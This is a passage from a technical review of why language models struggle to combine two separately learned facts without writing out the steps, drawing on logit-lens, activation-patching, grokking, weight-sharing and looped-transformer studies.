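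Among the questions for which both entities were decodable in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop cases. The answer therefore came first in many individual two-hop questions, even though the bridge entity came first on average. But if the two first appearances were unrelated and equally distributed, the answer would come first about half the time, and only the four-hop figure clearly exceeds that.

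Looking for the first appearance also favors common words. Liu and colleagues, following a procedure from Biran and colleagues, insert the vector from each source layer into every target layer and have the model generate three descriptions for each pair, which gives 96 descriptions per source layer in a 32-layer model. If a country's name turns up by accident in 1 percent of descriptions, it has a 62 percent chance of appearing at least once at any given source layer, including the first, compared with 9 percent for a name that turns up in 0.1 percent. Liu and colleagues warn that descriptions of vectors from shallow layers are noisy and often mention countries and cities, so they filtered them.

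Even if the answer really does appear early, the model may not use it at that point. To test this, they ran each question with noise added to the subject's embedding, copied single activations from this run into a normal one, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability more than corrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, it lowered the probability much less than corrupting the subject did, so the model with the clearest inversion depended less on its early activations at the end of the question. The test does not show which information mattered in either model, because those activations could carry the subject or a bridge entity rather than the answer.

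### Comparing the explanations

Some of the early answers may come from direct associations. Llama 3 8B solved 41 percent of the four-hop MQuAKE questions whose facts it knew, while even much stronger models were near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, most plausibly because many MQuAKE answers are easy to guess from the context. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when shortcuts were unavailable. Layer-order inversion could then describe how models answer guessable questions, and the account of Biran and colleagues could describe what happens when models have to look up each fact.

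The wording of the question may explain another difference. In "Mozart's mother's spouse", the bridge entity is a natural next word after "mother", so it can compete with the answer. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the word after the song title is "is", so "John Lennon" is not a likely output there. The competition Yu and colleagues found should therefore be weaker in the prompts Biran and colleagues used. Running both analyses on the same facts, phrased in both orders, would test this.

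Liu and colleagues can also explain back-patching by arguing that inserting a late-layer vector into an early layer strengthens the recall of later entities. Their account fits the repairs as well as the other two do, which makes it hard to refute. Their finding that answers are less decodable in failed cases doesn't distinguish it from them either, because under any explanation we would expect a model to represent an answer less clearly when it is about to give a different one.

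Filler tokens provide a more independent test of whether models fail because they have too few layers. A vector at one layer can depend only on vectors from earlier layers, at its own or earlier positions, so adding filler after the question allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Filler still nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions, which means a shortage of layers can't be the only reason for failure.

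Brauer and colleagues found that the model uses these extra positions. In DeepSeek V3, they replaced the stored keys and values at 100 filler tokens with those from another question, which asked for a different fact plus the same number. The typical rank of the other question's answer rose from 96 to 11. With filler, the last token also attended less to the question and more to the filler, which itself attended to the question. Extra positions may give the model more chances to recall each fact, as Liu and colleagues' account suggests. They may also help it complete the first hop in an earlier layer, which would fit Biran and colleagues' account.

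More layers should help if the order of lookups is the main problem. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch need a number of layers that grows linearly with the number of hops. Another solution is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. If the bridge entity emerges late in one pass, the model can still use it in the next pass to look up facts stored in the early layers.

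Subramani suggests that looping may explain Astra's large lead over Sol. Looping would be back-patching at every position, with weights trained for it. But Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumors. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to recurrence. Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show whether looping caused the improvement. Testing this would require two models with the same training data and amount of computation, only one of which reuses its layers.

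## Why training on separate facts does not teach a model to combine them

The training data of large models is enormous and often secret, so researchers can't easily rule out that a pretrained model answers the sushi question through a direct association between "sushi" and "Tokyo". They therefore train models on invented facts. Because they write the training data themselves, they know how often each fact appears and which facts appear together.

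### Delayed learning in a small model

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used a design that several later studies adopted. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000. They trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on all of these facts and on two-hop examples built from 95 percent of them, called the practiced facts. The model learns the other 5 percent, the isolated facts, only individually, because none of the two-hop training examples use them.

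After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99 percent of its training data, but its accuracy on new combinations of practiced facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of these combinations correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. For combinations of two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

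Wang and colleagues explain the delay by counting what the model has to store. With 7.2 two-hop examples per practiced fact, a model that memorizes everything must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations, or 313,600 items. A model that looks up one fact after the other needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Models learn to memorize faster, but training penalizes large weights and so gradually favors the solution that stores less. As this account predicts, models generalized sooner when trained on more two-hop examples per fact, but not when trained on more entities at the same ratio.

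The two copies also explain the failure on isolated facts. In experiments with the logit lens and activation patching, the model identified the bridge entity by layer 5 and looked up the second fact in the layers above. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. Because isolated facts never appear as the second fact in a training example, nothing in training makes the model store them in those layers.

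The model did succeed with isolated facts when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. This matches Greenblatt's finding that large models add two recalled numbers much more reliably than they use one recalled fact to look up another.

### Only the second fact needs practice

The original experiment tested combinations of either two practiced facts or two isolated ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also tests the two mixed cases, using the same kind of data and an 8-layer model. The last column of the table shows a modified model in which the upper and lower layers share weights.

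| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Model with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | About 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model can usually combine (sushi, country of origin, Japan) with (Japan, capital, Tokyo) when only the Tokyo fact has appeared in two-hop examples. When only the sushi fact has appeared in them, it almost always fails.

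For an isolated first fact to work, the upper layers have to recognize Japan whichever fact led to it. The researchers tested this by patching the vector after layer 5 at the first relation, where the logit lens shows the bridge entity. In a query that reaches Japan through sushi, they would replace this vector with the model's vector for Japan from another single fact, such as the country where Mount Fuji is. If the two vectors represent Japan the same way, the answer should still be "Tokyo". To ensure the model did not already have the answer at the second relation, they also replaced the vector there with one from a query with a different answer.

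Early in training, these replacements usually led to a wrong answer. Vectors from practiced facts became interchangeable first, around the time the model began to answer new combinations of practiced facts. Vectors from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as accuracy on isolated first facts rose. This timing is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the model can combine facts once it represents each entity consistently.

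### What the upper layers learn from single facts

The model fails to use an isolated second fact for a different reason. When answering a single-fact question about Japan's capital, the standard model has found "Tokyo" by layer 5. The upper layers only need to convert this answer into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

To check this, the researchers fitted a matrix that predicts the final-layer vector at a position from that position's vector in an earlier layer. For single facts, the fit from layer 5 was nearly perfect on new examples. For two-hop questions, it was clearly worse, because at layer 5 the model still has to bring the bridge entity from the first relation to the second and look up the answer.

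Blocking attention gives more direct evidence. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the subject reduced accuracy substantially in lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8.

Training on (Japan, capital, Tokyo) by itself teaches the lower layers to find Tokyo and the upper layers to pass it on. The upper layers never learn to get from a vector for Japan to Tokyo. This resembles the mismatch between two chained affine maps, except that here the upper layers lack the second map.

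If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers the missing lookup should repair the model. The researchers collected layer-5 vectors for entities and relations, paired them to match the isolated facts, and fed the pairs directly into layer 6. They then trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the correct answers. Accuracy on isolated second facts rose substantially, although the model had seen no new two-hop questions. The experiment identifies the missing skill, but it does not show that the model could learn it from ordinary text, because the pairs closely resemble what layer 6 receives during a two-hop question.

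### Using the same layers twice

A simpler fix is to give the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The model then runs the same four layers twice, which makes it a small looped transformer. The second pass can look up every fact that the first can, as long as the first pass represents Japan in a form that the first layer can read.

Training produced this form without extra instruction. The researchers compared the bridge entity's vector after layer 5 with its vector after layer 1 when the entity was an ordinary input. The cosine similarity was 0.81 with shared weights and about zero without them. Wang and colleagues had already found that a form of weight sharing helped with isolated facts, but they had not tested the mixed cases.

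The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper reports two different sets of accuracies for the shared-weight model. The main results give 97 percent with an isolated first fact and 84 percent with two isolated facts, while the appendix gives 80 and 60 percent.

Giving the upper layers a second copy of the facts does not fully replace sharing weights. In one control experiment, researchers trained the two halves of the model separately on all the single facts, without shared weights. Accuracy was high when only the second fact was isolated, but 25 percent when only the first was and 15 percent when both were. Both halves had learned the facts, but nothing forced them to represent entities in the same way.

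Weight sharing also worked on real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Accuracy with two isolated facts was 66 percent in a GPT-2-style model and 62 percent in a Llama-style one. However, the researchers chose an unusually dense part of the database so they could again include 7.2 two-hop examples per practiced fact. The ratio was only about 0.5 in a common set of Wikipedia-based questions, according to a study they cite. Their results therefore don't show how well weight sharing would work if combinations were as rare as they are in ordinary text.

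### Invented facts in pretrained models

Large pretrained models might not have the same problem, since they have already seen many combinations of facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tests this with Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned the models on 30 phrasings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning steps.

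On the other 243 pairs, the models did well when they wrote out the steps but were at chance when they answered directly. Llama and Qwen gave the correct answer no higher probability than an answer taken at random from another question. We would expect this from the results on small models, because both facts in these pairs were isolated.

The researchers then trained Llama to store the facts in the right order, changing only layers 0 to 12 for the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 for the second, but direct answers stayed close to chance. This is evidence against the idea that layer order alone causes the failure. Also, if order alone were the cause, accuracy should have been near 50 percent even before the intervention, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order about half the time. Storing a fact in a higher layer may not help if that layer can retrieve it only from "Hay"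 as an input word, and not from the vector the model produces when it is about to output "Hay".

The training also rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model could have used a correct representation of the bridge entity for the new questions.

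Models did better when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented first facts, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and asked for real attributes of that language, such as its creator. Llama recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. Without writing out the steps, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions, roughly a third of what it could have answered by combining the facts it recalled.

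The paper does not explain this difference, but it fits the pattern in the small models. A fact about a real programming language probably appeared in many combinations during pretraining, so the model would have had practice using it as the second fact. The invented fact always came first in these experiments. If this explanation is correct, accuracy should fall to chance when the invented fact comes second.

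The model could also combine two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document. But the researchers suspect it then learns to associate "Russ" directly with "Showing", without going through "Hay".

### Teaching a model that Japan is Japan

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) propose changing the training data instead of the architecture. Ordinary training doesn't teach a small model that "Japan" as the answer to one question is the same thing as "Japan" as the subject of another. They therefore added examples in which the input and the correct output are the same bridge entity, such as "Japan" followed by "Japan". They call these examples the identity bridge.

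The models were trained only on single facts and these copying examples, without any two-hop questions. When there was only one kind of first relation, models in the style of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma all answered almost every two-hop question correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine.

To explain why copying helps, Lin and colleagues analyzed a one-layer model that gives all input tokens equal attention. Each input token has a fixed list of scores for the possible answers, and the model adds up the lists. The table uses scores from an example in their proof and leaves out small terms that disappear when there are many entities.

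| Input | Japan | Tokyo | Other countries | Other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| country of origin | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| capital | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| sushi + country of origin | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Japan + capital | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| sushi + country of origin + capital | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

"Tokyo" has the highest score in the last row, although training never paired sushi with Tokyo. This works because the scores for "sushi" are exactly half of those for "Japan". Gradient descent tends to produce such similarities because it favors tables with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). The four scores that "sushi" and "Japan" give to "Japan" and "Tokyo" have a nuclear norm of 2.5. If "sushi" gave "Tokyo" a score of 0, it would be 2.83.

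They proved that, with the copying examples and enough entities, the solution that training favors answers every two-hop question correctly. Without the copying examples, the favored solution always scores the bridge entity higher than the answer. Both theorems apply to the one-layer model with a single relation for each step.

In this solution, the model links "sushi" directly to "Tokyo" without a second lookup, which may be why more relations cause errors. If sushi has several possible final answers, its scores are high for all of them, and adding a fixed list of scores for each relation cannot reliably select the right one. Stronger regularization, such as a larger penalty on big weights, restored much of the lost accuracy. It also made the vector for "sushi, country of origin" more similar to the vector for "Japan", so the model may rely less on the direct link.

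The ability to repeat a word on request isn't enough by itself for a model to combine facts. Lin and colleagues suggest that this ability means pretrained models already have an identity bridge. The fine-tuned models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* were pretrained, yet they failed to combine two invented facts.

### Exposure during pretraining

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether models can learn to combine facts stated in ordinary sentences instead of symbols. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a birthplace, and with one friend and one enemy. They divided these people into two groups, with each person's friend and enemy in the same group as that person. Pretraining included the biographies of both groups, but it included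 statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, only for the exposed group.

A GPT-2 model trained without any combined statements recalled about 97 percent of single facts but answered only about 1 percent of two-hop questions correctly. Increasing the model's size, up to 774 million parameters, did not help. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine formats for adding material about the exposed people, eight of which included combined statements. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the rest. The table shows two-hop accuracy for some of the formats.

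| Combined statements in pretraining | Exposed people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Structured triplets that leave out the name | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triplets, with and without the name | 76% | 1% |

Statements that name the friend did not help alone, presumably because the model never had to infer who the friend was. No format helped with the other people or with three-hop questions. A Llama-style model gave similar results. Some formats also made the model forget single facts about the unexposed people, but in the last row it still recalled 82 percent of those facts, so forgetting can't explain the failure.

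The researchers conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if it has seen that person in combined statements. The model's success may partly be memory, because the pretraining statements were about the same people as the test questions. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

The design also can't show whether the first or the second fact needs the exposure, because friends always belonged to the same group. The results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggest that the second does, but that exposure is not strictly necessary, since a model with shared weights could combine isolated facts.

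### When separate facts do combine

In one kind of task, models easily combine many separately learned facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The models memorized the graph's edges, which are pairs of neighboring nodes. For 75 percent of the paths, they also learned to name the first node when given only the last. The researchers then tested them on the same task for the remaining paths, of which the models had seen only the edges.

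The models reached up to 100 percent accuracy on paths of as many as ten edges, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. This is surprising because a model answering step by step would have to trace the path back through each edge, and such a long chain of lookups should be extremely difficult to learn without guidance on the intermediate steps.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of memory. In associative memory, each node has an arbitrary vector e, and a matrix W stores which nodes are neighbors. In geometric memory, the positions of the vectors store this information:

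associative score of nodes u and v = eᵤ · W eᵥ

geometric score of nodes u and v = eᵤ · eᵥ

Suppose all nodes on path A have vectors close to (1, 0) and all nodes on path B have vectors close to (0, 1). Then A's last node has a dot product of about 1 with A's first node and about 0 with B's first node. The model can find the right first node in one step, even though the first and last nodes never appeared together in training.

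In the trained models, the vectors for the first and last nodes of a path were closer to each other than to those of other paths. A weaker version of this structure appeared even when a model trained only on edges, so the path questions did not create it. Models failed to learn the long chains when the nodes' vectors were fixed during training.

It is only partly clear why training produces this structure. In small graphs, models could memorize every edge with fixed vectors, so they did not need geometric memory. This associative memory also formed much faster, in two training steps compared with about 100 for geometric memory. In a simpler model without intermediate layers, the geometry arises because training tends to strengthen the broadest patterns in the graph. These patterns also dominate when we follow edges many times, so they contain information about distant nodes.

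The edges of the test paths are also isolated facts in the sense used above, but this result is compatible with the failures on two-hop questions because the path task requires less. Every edge in it has the same meaning and the question never changes, so the model only needs to know which nodes belong together. In the random facts of Wang and colleagues, each entity has 20 labeled relations. Two steps from an entity can follow 400 different routes and reach roughly 360 of the 2,000 entities, so knowing that an entity is nearby hardly narrows down the answer. The model has to use the two relations to choose exactly one.

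The path models were also trained on each edge in both directions, which proved necessary for large graphs, whereas the two-hop models learned each fact in only one direction.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that vectors were also arranged meaningfully in the two-hop experiments, where entities with many of the same neighbors had more similar vectors at layer 5. The model still failed on isolated second facts, so this arrangement did not replace the second lookup. The identity bridge gives "sushi" scores like those of "Japan", which is enough when each subject has one possible answer but not when the model has to choose among several.

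The findings are therefore compatible as long as neither is taken as a general rule. Models can combine separately learned facts when closeness between vectors is enough to find the answer, but a standard transformer does much worse when it must use a particular relation to look up a second fact that appeared only on its own in training.

### Looped models under the Jacobian lens

The weight-sharing experiments used small models that ran their layers twice. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examined two larger looped models trained on ordinary text. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs all 48 of its layers four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion, has a block of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, with two separate layers before it and two after.

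When the prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the Jacobian lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in Ouro's first loop. "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained readable in the third and fourth. Ouro is trained to predict the next word at the end of every loop, so each loop ends with a vector close to a form that the unembedding matrix can map to words. The next loop then converts this vector back into the model's internal form rather than carrying it forward unchanged. This is similar to the conversion that a standard model lacks when it has to use an answer as the subject of a second lookup.

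Huginn, by contrast, seems to recompute the answer continually rather than store it. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first by the second or third repetition and could still be read with the lens near the end. But Huginn receives the original input again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid removed this input from the eighth repetition onward, the median rank of the expected answers immediately worsened from 11 to 2,749, and then to about 40,000.

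Recomputation also makes looped models harder to edit. The researchers repeated the Anthropic study's test of swapping countries, months, animals and numbers. In Ouro, the swap produced the intended answer in 38 percent of cases when applied in loops 2 to 4, but in only 21 percent when applied in loop 2 alone. In the failed cases, later loops usually restored the original answer.

On two-hop questions, replacing the bridge entity produced the intended answer in 29 percent of cases in Ouro and 6 percent in Huginn, which are both looped models, and in 52 percent in Qwen 3.6 27B, which is not looped. Without any intervention, Ouro answered 48 percent of the questions correctly, Huginn 28 percent, and Qwen 63 percent. Qwen has about ten times as many parameters as Ouro and was trained differently, so these scores don't show whether looping helps or hurts.
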